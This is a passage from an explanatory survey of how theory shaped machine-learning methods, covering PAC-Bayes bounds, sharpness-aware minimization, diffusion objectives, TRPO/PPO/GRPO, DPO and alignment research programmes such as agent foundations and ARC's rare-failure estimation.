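| Test error of the original network | 1.8% | 1.5% | 50.8% |
| Test error of networks drawn from $Q$ | 3.4% | 3.5% | 50.3% |
| Bound on the error of networks drawn from $Q$ | 16.1% | 22.3% | Vacuous |

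They used a version of the bound that is tighter when the training error is near zero. The square-root formula would give about 24.5% for the first network. Unlike the older bounds, this one distinguishes networks trained on true labels from those trained on random ones. The KL divergence for the first network is only 0.011 per weight, so the data had barely constrained most of the weights.

The bound is a poor guide to design. The network with two layers of 1,200 units had a lower test error than the one with a single layer of 600, but a higher bound, so a developer choosing by the bound would have picked the worse network. The bound was also about five times the true error, whereas testing on 10,000 held-out images gives an upper limit only half a percentage point above the measured error. And the bound applies to the noisy networks, not to the one the developer trained. *Non-vacuous Generalization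 Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) seeks bounds for trained networks without modifying them.

### Bounds for language models

For language models, theorists usually put all of $Q$ on a single network, which makes the KL divergence the logarithm of one over the probability that $P$ gives that network. If $P$ gives higher probability to networks that compress into shorter files, the divergence is about 0.69 for each bit of the compressed file. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 124 million weights, and storing them at 16 bits each would give a divergence of about 1.4 billion. With 8 million training documents, the penalty would be more than nine times the range of the loss. Compressing the network to one megabyte would reduce the penalty to about 0.6 times the range.

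In 2024 Sanae Lotfi and colleagues obtained the first informative bounds for language models in this way. During training, they changed GPT-2's weights only along a small number of random directions, so that the trained model would compress well. They also mixed a little random guessing into its predictions, because the theorem requires a loss with an upper limit, which the usual loss lacks. Their best bound was about 12.1 bits per token. Guessing uniformly from the vocabulary gives a loss of 15.6 bits, and an ordinary GPT-2 of this size reaches about 4.5.

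A second paper by Lotfi's group that year counted tokens instead of documents as data points. This required a different theorem because tokens in a text are not independent. But there are about a thousand times as many tokens as documents, so the network needs much less compression, and the resulting bounds were informative for models as large as LLaMA 2 with 70 billion weights.

Marc Finzi and colleagues used bounds of this kind in 2025 to study why larger models generalize better. Their bound on the gap between training and test loss depends on the number of weights per training token, how much the loss varies from token to token, and how much accuracy the model loses when its weights are stored with fewer bits. If a developer splits compute between model size and training data as Hoffmann and colleagues measured, the number of weights per token stays constant as models grow and the other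 two quantities fall, so the bound on the gap shrinks.

None of these bounds seems to have led a developer to build a language model differently. The restricted GPT-2 was easier to certify than an ordinary one, but no one would choose it for its predictions. Finzi and colleagues took the best split as given and explained a benefit of following it. Simon and colleagues, in describing the theory they expect to succeed, favour accurate predictions of average behaviour over rigorous worst-case bounds.

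### Testing the measures against each other

A bound that is far too large could still be useful if the quantity inside it rose and fell with test error. Yiding Jiang and colleagues tested this in a paper presented in 2020. They trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks, varying settings such as width, depth, learning rate and weight decay, and checked how well each of more than 40 measures ranked the networks by generalization. Several measures based on the size of the weights ranked them backwards. According to *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021), measures of sharpness did best.

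Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and colleagues objected later in 2020 that averaging over many comparisons can hide consistent failures. A measure that explains generalization should predict what happens when the width changes as well as when the learning rate changes. They therefore scored each measure by its worst result across many such comparisons, and none did better than chance. Sharpness often predicts generalization on average for small image classifiers, but it is not a reliable explanation.

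Sharpness also depends on which weights represent a given function. Suppose a network with two weights computes $abx$ and has loss $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$. The settings $a=b=1$ and $a=10$, $b=0.1$ compute the same function, but the largest curvature of the loss is $a^2+b^2$, which is 2 for the first and about 100 for the second. Laurent Dinh and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that such rescaling can make a ReLU network look arbitrarily sharp. Adaptive sharpness removes this problem by making each weight's perturbation proportional to the weight's size.

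In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023), Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues tested adaptive sharpness mostly on transformers. Among 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, the correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative. In several experiments, the sharper networks did better on images unlike the training data. Sharpness correlated more closely with training settings such as the learning rate than with generalization.

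### From the bound to sharpness-aware minimization

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is the clearest case of a training method that came out of a PAC-Bayes argument. The argument was in print beforehand. In *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017), Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues, including McAllester, split the bound into a KL divergence and an "expected sharpness", the average rise in training loss under random noise. Neyshabur was then one of the inventors of SAM, which Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, introduced with a theorem of the form

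$$L_{\text{test}}(\theta) \le \max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho} L(\theta+\epsilon) + h\!\left(\frac{\|\theta\|^2}{\rho^2}\right)$$

where $L$ is the training loss, $\rho$ is the radius of a neighbourhood around the weights, and $h$ is an increasing function. The theorem suggests lowering the highest loss in the neighbourhood, not just the loss at its centre. Foret and colleagues replaced $h$ with ordinary weight decay, because its exact form depends on details of the proof.

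Finding the highest nearby loss exactly would be too slow, so they used a first-order expansion:

$$L(\theta+\epsilon) \approx L(\theta) + \epsilon\cdot\nabla L(\theta)$$

Among all steps of length $\rho$, the one along the gradient raises this the most. Each SAM update therefore climbs to a nearby point with a higher loss, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights:

$$\hat\epsilon = \rho\,\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{\|\nabla L(\theta)\|}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta+\hat\epsilon)$$

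The exact derivative of the loss at the raised point has another term, because $\hat\epsilon$ itself changes with $\theta$. Foret and colleagues dropped that term to save computation, and in an experiment, dropping it also gave a lower test error than keeping it.

Each update needs two gradients instead of one, so a fair comparison gives ordinary training twice as many passes through the data. These are the error rates on ImageNet for residual networks of three depths:

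| Network | SAM, 100 passes | Ordinary training, 200 passes | SAM, 200 passes | Ordinary training, 400 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 layers | 22.5% | 22.3% | 21.4% | 22.3% |
| 101 layers | 20.2% | 20.9% | 19.4% | 22.3% |
| 152 layers | 19.2% | 20.3% | 18.5% | 20.9% |

SAM didn't help the smallest network in the shorter comparison, but it helped the larger ones in both comparisons. In long runs, networks trained with SAM kept improving, while those trained the ordinary way stalled or overfitted. On CIFAR-100, SAM cut the error of a wide residual network from 16.1% to 12.8%. It helped most when the training labels were unreliable. With 40% of CIFAR-10's training labels randomly changed, SAM raised accuracy on correctly labelled test images from 68.8% to 93.4%.

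### The bound's perturbation and SAM's

McAllester's bound concerns the average loss when random noise is added to the weights. Foret and colleagues replaced this average with the worst loss within some distance $\rho$ of the weights. They observed that the noise rarely moves the weights farther than $\rho$, so the average can't be much higher than that worst loss. This replacement is valid, but it can only make the bound looser.

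The difference is enormous in a large network. Near a minimum, noise of length $\rho$ spread over $k$ weights raises the loss by about

$$\frac{\rho^2}{2}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{tr}(H)}{k}$$

on average, where $\mathrm{tr}(H)$, the trace of the Hessian, is the sum of its eigenvalues. The worst step of the same length raises it by about $\tfrac12\rho^2\lambda_{\max}$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue. Suppose a network has a million weights, a trace of 1,000 and a largest eigenvalue of 100. With $\rho=0.05$, the average rise is about 0.000001 and the worst is 0.125, a hundred thousand times as much.

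The bound is also vacuous for the networks that Foret and colleagues trained. They note in their proof that it exceeds 1 once $\|\theta\|^2$ is above $\rho^2(e^{4n/k}-1)$. For the wide residual network, with about 36 million weights ($k$), 50,000 training images ($n$) and $\rho=0.05$, that happens when the norm of the weights is above about 0.004, and a trained network's norm is far larger. The theorem suggested what to minimize but didn't guarantee that minimizing it would help.

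SAM also departs from the theorem, which uses one perturbation for the whole training set. In practice, Foret and colleagues divided each batch among several chips and computed the worst perturbation separately for each chip's share of $m$ examples. Smaller values of $m$ nonetheless gave lower test error.

In *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2022) compared the three versions on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Random perturbations, which match the bound most closely, barely improved on ordinary training, and the worst perturbation for the whole training set didn't help much either. Only the version with a separate perturbation for each group of 128 examples reduced test error substantially. Extending the bound to this version makes it looser still, so a developer judging by the bounds would expect this version to perform worst.

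### Is flatness the reason?

SAM finds flatter minima. In one test by Foret and colleagues, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian ended at about 1 with SAM and 24 without it. Ordinary gradient descent also limits this curvature, through its learning rate. But low worst-case loss doesn't seem to explain SAM's benefit, because finding the worst nearby point more accurately didn't help. When Foret and colleagues used five climbing steps instead of one on CIFAR-10, they found points with much higher loss, but the test error stayed at 2.77%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion likewise saw no noticeable improvement from ten steps.

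They also found a flatter network that generalized worse. SAM with batches of 1,024 examples reached a flatter minimum than ordinary training with batches of 128, even when they measured sharpness on small groups of examples. Its test error was higher, at 6.80% against 6.17% on CIFAR-10 and 28.31% against 25.06% on CIFAR-100. They suggest that SAM changes which of the many solutions that fit the training data perfectly gradient descent finds. They proved that this can improve generalization in a simplified linear network, more so when each example gets its own perturbation.

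In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) showed on a small problem that flatness and generalization do not always occur together. Each input is a list of 1s and −1s, and the label is the product of the first two numbers. They measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian and trained with SAM on one example at a time.

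| Two-layer network | Does every flattest solution generalize? | Does the network trained with SAM generalize? |
|---|---|---|
| Without biases | Yes | Yes |
| With biases | No | No |
| With simplified batch normalization | Yes | Yes |
| With simplified layer normalization | No | Yes |

When the first layer has biases, a network can fit the training data with one hidden unit per example, each active only for that example. This solution is as flat as any perfect fit can be, but it fails on every input outside the training set. With layer normalization, which rescales each example's signals separately, equally flat solutions that don't generalize also exist. SAM still found one that generalized, so something besides flatness must have led to it. Wen and colleagues had expected SAM to fail in this case, and they don't know what the other mechanism is.

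There are other candidates. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features* (2023) reports that networks trained with SAM represent their inputs using fewer independent directions. *Towards Understanding The Calibration Benefits of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) shows that, with one example per batch and a small enough $\rho$, the climbing step divides the network's probability for the correct label by at least $e^{\rho\|g\|/2}$, where $g$ is the gradient. With $\rho=0.05$ and a gradient of length 10, a probability of 90% falls to 70% or less. SAM then computes its update using this lower probability, which may counteract overconfidence.

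SAM therefore counts as "prompted". The PAC-Bayes argument came first and led to the method, but the version that works departs from the bound, and flatness only partly explains its success.

Researchers were still refining SAM in 2025 and 2026. *Explicit Eigenvalue Regularization Improves Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) again starts from a PAC-Bayes bound, with an assumption similar to Foret and colleagues', and *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) proposes a more faithful implementation. SAM has been most useful for image classifiers, including vision transformers, and for fine-tuning. Developers don't seem to use it to pretrain large language models. Pretraining has little overfitting for SAM or dropout to reduce, and SAM's second gradient would nearly double the computation in a very expensive run.

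One recent use of SAM depends on flatness more directly. In 2025 Chongyu Fan and colleagues applied it to unlearning, which means training a language model to lose particular knowledge, such as how to make a weapon. A little fine-tuning can often bring the knowledge back. Since this fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, they used SAM to find weights where the knowledge stays suppressed after small changes, which made it harder to recover. The goal here is to resist the worst small change to the weights, so the argument for using SAM doesn't need a generalization bound.

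## Deriving a training objective for diffusion, reinforcement learning and preferences

SAM changes how a developer minimizes a loss, but the developer has to choose the loss first. This is fairly easy for a classifier, because the training data contain the right answers. It is harder when a network has to generate images, act in an environment that responds to its actions, or write replies that people can judge only by comparing them. Researchers derived objectives for all three tasks before anyone had a system that worked well with them.

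### Learning to reverse noise

An image generator needs a probability distribution over images that it can draw from. A network can easily give every image a positive score, but turning scores into probabilities means dividing by their sum over all possible images, which nobody can compute. Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics*, avoided the sum with an idea from physics. If a system changes slowly enough, the change can run backwards along nearly the same path. They therefore destroyed each training image in many tiny steps, shrinking it slightly each time and adding a little Gaussian noise $z_t$:

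$$x_t = \sqrt{1-\beta_t}\;x_{t-1} + \sqrt{\beta_t}\;z_t$$

After enough steps only noise remains, and noise is easy to sample. To generate an image, the developer starts from noise and undoes the steps. A result from the 1940s shows that if every $\beta_t$ is small, undoing a step also means sampling from a Gaussian, so the network only has to supply a mean and a variance. A large step has no such simple reversal, because many different images could have led to the same noisy one.

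Training a diffusion model lowers an upper bound on the average number of bits needed to encode an image. Apart from terms at the two ends of the chain, this bound is a sum of KL divergences, one per step. Each measures how far the network's reverse step is from the correct one, which the developer can calculate during training from the original image. Both steps are Gaussian, so each divergence has a simple formula, and learning a distribution over images becomes ordinary regression.

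The method was not competitive for five years. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) wrote in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* that they knew of no earlier demonstration that a diffusion model could make high-quality images.

### Dropping the prescribed weights

Ho and colleagues trained the network to look at a noisy image and predict the noise $\epsilon$ in it. Let $\bar\alpha_t$ be the product of $1-\beta$ over the first $t$ steps. With one of the two reverse-step variances they tried, the bound then becomes a weighted sum of squared errors:

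$$\sum_t \frac{\beta_t}{2(1-\beta_t)(1-\bar\alpha_t)}\;\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2$$

With the 1,000 steps that Ho and colleagues used, the weight is about 0.27 at the second step, where the noise is invisible, and about 0.0055 halfway through. The derived objective therefore weights errors in removing invisible noise about 50 times as heavily as errors in recovering an image from heavy noise. Ho and colleagues replaced all the weights with 1 and measured image quality on CIFAR-10 by FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better).

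| What the network predicts | Weights from the bound | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the previous, less noisy image | 13.22 | Unstable |
| Noise | 13.51 | 3.17 |

The encoding limit got slightly worse, from 3.70 to 3.75 bits per colour value, as expected, since the new objective no longer minimized it. More than half of those bits described details people cannot see. The change had some theoretical support, because Ho and colleagues had shown that predicting noise is equivalent to an older method, denoising score matching, whose users already weighted the noise levels in a similar way. *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2021) also uses that connection to explain the better images. But Ho and colleagues wrote that simplicity and experiments ultimately justified their design.

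The method was probably delayed mostly by the lack of better network designs. The bound's own weights had not held it back, since Ho and colleagues got good results with them on CIFAR-10. Their upper bound was 3.70 bits per dimension, compared with 5.40 for the 2015 model, and their FID was 13.51, slightly better than the 14.73 of BigGAN, a leading generator of another kind (lower is better for both measures).

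### From many small steps to an equation

Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, let the steps become infinitely small. Noising is then a continuous random process, with a function $f$ for the shrinking and $g$ for the rate of added noise. They showed that a process with no randomness gives the same distribution of images at every moment:

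$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f(x,t) - \tfrac12\,g(t)^2\,\nabla_x \log p_t(x)$$

The last factor, called the score, points toward more probable images. It equals the network's prediction of the noise in the image, multiplied by a negative number that depends on the noise level, so an existing diffusion model can use the equation without retraining.

Suppose the data are single numbers from a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and noising adds noise with a standard deviation of 10 without shrinking the data. The noisy numbers have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{101}$, or about 10.05. Following the equation backwards divides each number by 10.05, so a number that starts at 20.1 always ends at 2.0.

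A smooth path allows longer steps than a random one. With a standard equation solver, Song and colleagues cut the number of network evaluations by over 90% with no visible loss of quality. But when they followed the equation in 1,000 fixed steps instead of using the solver, the FID was 3.59, worse than the original random sampler's 3.24.

A month earlier, Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, had already made sampling 10 to 50 times faster by a different derivation, which generalizes the noising chain so that its reversal can be deterministic. But the equation led to further gains. Part of it is linear in the image, so *DPM-Solver* (2022) solves that part exactly and approximates only the network's part. This gave good images in 10 to 20 evaluations, where a general solver had needed about 60. The crudest version of the solver is the 2020 method, as *Generative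 Models* (2026) also shows. According to *Speed-accuracy relations for diffusion models* (2024), developers now widely use the deterministic equation because it is faster and more accurate.

The same mathematics shows how to steer a generator toward a label $y$, by adding $\nabla_x\log p_t(y\mid x)$ to the score. It gives this term a weight of 1, but here too practice departed from the theory. Prafulla Dhariwal and Alex Nichol found in 2021 that they needed a larger weight to get images that clearly matched the label.

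Song and colleagues also explain that a network with enough capacity and data can learn the right score at every noise level, so any positive weights in the loss have the same solution. The weights matter in practice because real networks fall short of that solution, and the theory doesn't show at which noise levels accuracy matters most. The training objective therefore counts as "prompted". The solvers count as "steered" because their design follows from the equation and they are fast for the reason given.

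### A bound on how far a policy may move

In reinforcement learning, a network called the policy chooses actions, and training raises its expected total reward $\eta$. A developer usually collects experience with the current policy and then uses it to improve the policy. But a changed policy gets into different situations, so the old experience becomes misleading if the change is large.

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, proved a limit on the damage, extending a 2002 result by Sham Kakade and John Langford. Let $L(\pi)$ be the estimated reward of a new policy $\pi$, on the assumption that it meets the same situations as the old one. Then

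$$\eta(\pi) \ge L(\pi) - C\,\max_s \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big), \qquad C = \frac{4\epsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $s$ is a situation, $\gamma$ is the factor by which each step of delay discounts a reward, and $\epsilon$ is the largest advantage, meaning the most that any single action can beat or fall short of the old policy's average. The right side equals the old policy's true reward when nothing changes, so any update that raises the right side raises the true reward by at least as much.

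With the usual $\gamma = 0.99$, $C$ is $39{,}600\,\epsilon$. A KL divergence of $k$ can raise $L$ by at most about $141\,\epsilon\sqrt{k}$, so the bound can guarantee an improvement only if $k$ is below about 0.00001. Schulman and colleagues recognized that the theoretical penalty would make the steps very small, so they replaced it with a fixed limit on the KL divergence. They then limited the average over situations, because limiting the maximum would have required a separate constraint for every situation. In later experiments on simulated robots, the best limits for this method, called TRPO, were between 0.04 and 0.13, thousands of times larger than the 0.00001 or so at which the guarantee ends.

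TRPO still improved fairly steadily with little tuning. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) described the average-based limit as heuristic until then, and proved a bound on how much worse a step within that limit can make the policy.

### Clipping and the code around it

TRPO needs an expensive calculation at each step. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, looked for something that ordinary gradient descent could handle. Let $r$ be the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, and $A$ the action's advantage. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) maximizes the average of

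$$\min\big(rA,\ \mathrm{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where $\epsilon$ is now a setting, typically 0.2. If a good action had a probability of 0.10, raising it to 0.12 improves the objective, but raising it further gains nothing.

The bound suggests a KL penalty, but the PPO paper favored clipping because it scored higher in experiments. The paper compared the two on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where an untrained policy scores 0 and the best run scores 1. Clipping scored 0.82 and the best KL penalty scored 0.74. With no restriction, the score was −0.39, mainly because of one task that went very badly.

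Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, then found nine changes in the standard PPO code that the PPO paper had barely described or left out, such as rescaling the rewards, normalizing the inputs and lowering the learning rate over time. They removed them from PPO and added them to TRPO, tuning each version separately. The numbers are average rewards on three tasks.

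| Method | Walker | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO without the extras | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO without clipping, with extras | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |
| TRPO with extras | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |

On every task, adding the extras made more difference than switching between the two methods. PPO with the extras but no clipping beat PPO with clipping but no extras, though clipping seemed to help on the walking task.

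Clipping also doesn't keep $r$ inside its range. At the start of each update $r$ is 1 for every action, so the first gradient step is the same with or without clipping and can overshoot. Once $r$ passes the limit on the favourable side, the objective is flat, so there is no gradient to bring it back. Engstrom and colleagues found that the largest ratios regularly exceeded the limit. However, the average KL divergence stayed small in all the well-tuned runs, so their results are evidence against clipping as the mechanism but don't settle whether small policy changes are necessary.

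*Mirror Learning* (2022) acknowledges that PPO works even though it breaks the core principle of trust-region methods. It offers a broader theory, published five years after PPO, and *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) explains that this theory gives PPO's clipped objective an improvement guarantee. TRPO and PPO both count as "prompted".

### Reinforcement learning for language models

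For a language model, the policy's actions are tokens. In 2022 OpenAI used PPO to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on human preferences. PPO normally needs a second network to estimate the expected reward, which takes a lot of memory and compute at this scale. DeepSeek's group relative policy optimization (GRPO), introduced in 2024 and later used to train its reasoning model R1, replaces that network with a simple comparison between answers. The model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right, and a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the right answers have an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58.

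Published recipes for reasoning models mostly use GRPO or a close relative, with rewards from a program that checks the answer. The leading American labs don't disclose their recipes. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping, and developers have adjusted the method by experiment. In 2025 a team at ByteDance raised the upper limit on $r$ from 1.2 to 1.28, because the old limit let a token with a probability of 0.01 rise only to 0.012 in one update, which discouraged the model from trying new approaches. Zichen Liu and colleagues dropped the division by the standard deviation, arguing that it gives too much weight to questions that the model nearly always or nearly never gets right.

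*Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) still starts from a version of the 2015 bound, adapted to language models, and, like TRPO, replaces the worst case with an average. But if a whole answer counts as one action, the policy doesn't influence which question comes next, so $L$ is exact on average and the bound has less to correct. Limiting the step then mainly protects against the noise from sampling only a few answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers the basics through reasoning models, still repeats the lesson of Engstrom and colleagues that the implementation is part of the algorithm.

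### Cancelling the normalizer

A program can check a sum but not whether a reply is helpful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses human comparisons instead. The developer first fine-tunes a model on good examples, which gives a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. People then compare pairs of its answers, and a reward model learns to assign each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a number $r(x,y)$ that predicts their choices through the Bradley–Terry formula:

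$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

A reward gap of 1 means that people choose the better answer 73% of the time. Finally, reinforcement learning, usually PPO, looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The penalty keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.

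Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the last two stages can be a single one. Writing out the KL divergence turns the objective into

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator is almost a probability distribution, but it doesn't sum to 1. Dividing it by its sum over all answers, $Z(x)$, makes it one:

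$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The objective is now $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \beta\log Z(x)$. The second term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is smallest when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. This much was already known, and it was little use on its own because nobody can add up $Z(x)$ over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula for the reward:

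$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, so it cancels. What remains depends only on each answer's log-ratio, $d(y) = \log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, which measures how far training has raised or lowered that answer's probability. The developer can therefore train the policy directly on pairs of a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, with the loss

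$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,d(y_w) - d(y_l)\,]\big)$$

Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model and generates no text during training.

### Tests and adoption

In the cleanest test, the model had to write positive film reviews, and a classifier supplied the true reward. For any given KL divergence from the reference model, DPO earned more reward than PPO, even when PPO could use the true reward. Since both pursue the same objective, this suggests that PPO was optimizing it poorly. When the task was to summarize forum posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. Human judges chose DPO over PPO in 58% of direct comparisons. The dialogue experiment lacked a proper PPO comparison, because the only available PPO model did no better than its untuned base. The largest model in any of these experiments had 6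 billion parameters.

The derivation also determines how much weight each pair gets, with the most going to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

Developers of open models quickly adopted DPO for its simpler code and more stable training, advantages that *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also lists. Meta used it for Llama 3 in 2024, after finding that it took less computation than PPO-style methods on large models and worked better. The Allen Institute for AI still used DPO in Olmo 3 in late 2025, followed by reinforcement learning with checkable rewards.

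### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between two log-ratios. Suppose training makes the preferred answer ten times less likely and the rejected one a thousand times less likely. With $\beta=0.1$, the loss still falls, from 0.69 to 0.49, and the lost probability goes to answers that nobody has compared.

Some decline in the preferred answer's probability is legitimate, since that answer may be mediocre and the best policy would favour something better. But a fixed dataset doesn't ensure that the lost probability moves to better answers. In 2024, Noam Razin and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights to prefer some refusals of unsafe requests over others, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The effect was strongest when the model represented the two answers similarly, so that lowering the probability of one also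 lowered the other's. Meta had also seen preferred answers lose probability. It added a term to the loss that directly raises their probability, and it left formatting tokens out of the comparison because they appear in both answers.

This failure is consistent with the derivation, which shows that DPO and RLHF have the same best policy if the comparisons cover every answer the model might give. With limited data they can differ, because RLHF generates new answers during training and applies the reward model and the KL penalty to them.

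Comparisons with online training, in which the model keeps generating new answers, support the same conclusion. In 2025 Jack Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta trained an 8-billion-weight model on mathematics and on general instructions. DPO on a fixed dataset did clearly worse than GRPO. When they regenerated the pairs from the current model, even occasionally, DPO did about as well as GRPO, so the fresh answers mattered more than the choice between the two losses. The same year, Gokul Swamy and colleagues asked why online training helps, given that it adds no human judgments. Their experiments best supported the explanation that judging an answer is often simpler than writing one, so a reward model can learn from fewer comparisons than a policy needs.

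The reference model, which enters the loss only because of the KL penalty, may not be essential. In 2024 Yu Meng and colleagues removed it and divided each answer's log-probability by the answer's length, and their method outscored DPO on several chat benchmarks.

On balance, DPO counts as "steered". The derivation came first and determined the whole loss, including the weight of each pair, and the film-review test confirmed that the loss optimizes the RLHF objective without reinforcement learning. Meta's version, which adds a term, is closer to "prompted".

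## What theory-first alignment programmes have delivered

AI alignment is the attempt to build systems that pursue what their developers and users intend. DPO trains a model on people's comparisons of answers, but people can only compare answers they can judge, and a model can give the preferred answer for a bad reason. Some alignment researchers start from mathematics because they expect both problems to get worse as models become more capable than the people judging them. Most of their programmes are too far from a finished method to be given one of the four verdicts, but we can still ask what each one recommends and whether anyone has acted on it.

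### Agent foundations

Agent foundations studies what it means for any system to hold beliefs, pursue goals and reason about itself. One representative result is a theorem about uncertainty in mathematics. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, so the reasoner must assign probability 1 to the correct value of the trillionth digit of π and 0 to every other value, even if it has no time to calculate the digit.

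In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, proposed a standard that a limited reasoner can meet. It treats the reasoner's current probabilities as prices in a market, where a share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader, meaning an efficient computer program, can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. If the price of "this digit is a 7" stayed at $0.30 for digit after digit, and only one digit in ten was a 7, a trader that sold a share each time would gain $0.20 per share on average, forever. A logical inductor's prices must therefore move to $0.10, unless some efficient program can find a better pattern in the digits.

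Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can meet this standard, and that its probabilities become consistent with one another in the limit. The program simulates more and more traders and finds prices that none of them can exploit, which is far too slow to be practical. The theorem describes good reasoning but doesn't identify anything a developer could change in a neural network, and there seems to be no record of anyone using it to train one.

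Alex Altair, who works on agent foundations, explained in 2025 why the field runs so few experiments. Altair was still forming conjectures and checking whether their assumptions matched reality, and could not see how training networks would help at that stage. After more than three years, Altair had no theory with claims strong enough to test and thought getting one might take a few more years, but insisted that the point was to apply it eventually. MIRI stopped this line of research in 2024 to focus on policy and public communication, though smaller groups continue it.

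### Heuristic arguments and rare failures

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded, wants to use its mathematics to estimate the probability of catastrophe from a model's weights, and then train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. Testing can miss rare failures. If a model causes a disaster on one input in a billion, a developer who tests it on 10,000 inputs has a 0.001% chance of seeing that happen.

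The estimates would come from heuristic arguments, which start from the assumption that quantities are independent and are adjusted when someone finds a connection. Number theorists have long reasoned this way. Near one million, about one number in 14 is prime. If n and n + 2 were prime independently of each other, both would be prime for about one n in 191. Adjusting for simple connections, such as n and n + 2 being both odd or both even, raises this to about one in 145. Such an estimate doesn't require a proof, and it can improve as people find more connections.

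In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested early methods for estimating the probability of rare events in small language models, where the event was the model producing a particular unlikely token. One method fitted a probability distribution to the model's internal signals and extrapolated it. The other searched for inputs likely to produce the token and corrected the estimate for having searched. Both beat random sampling, but the search method did better, and it is closer to ordinary testing than to an explanation of the model. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this work, describes how the team then turned to simpler networks and a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. It holds that anything that can be estimated by running a network on random inputs can be estimated at least as well from the network's structure.

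ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports the main result so far. It concerns fully connected ReLU networks with random weights, drawn with the variance of $2/n$ that He and colleagues derived in 2015, and the task is to estimate the network's average output. For a single unit whose input is Gaussian with standard deviation $s$, the answer is a formula:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(z,0)] = \frac{s}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.40\,s$$

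Ten thousand random samples would give the same number with an error of about $0.006\,s$. In later layers, a unit's input is only nearly Gaussian. ARC's algorithm passes the Gaussian approximation from layer to layer and tracks the largest departures from it. For a network of width $n$ and a target error $\varepsilon$, sampling takes on the order of $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ operations and the algorithm takes $n/\varepsilon^2$.

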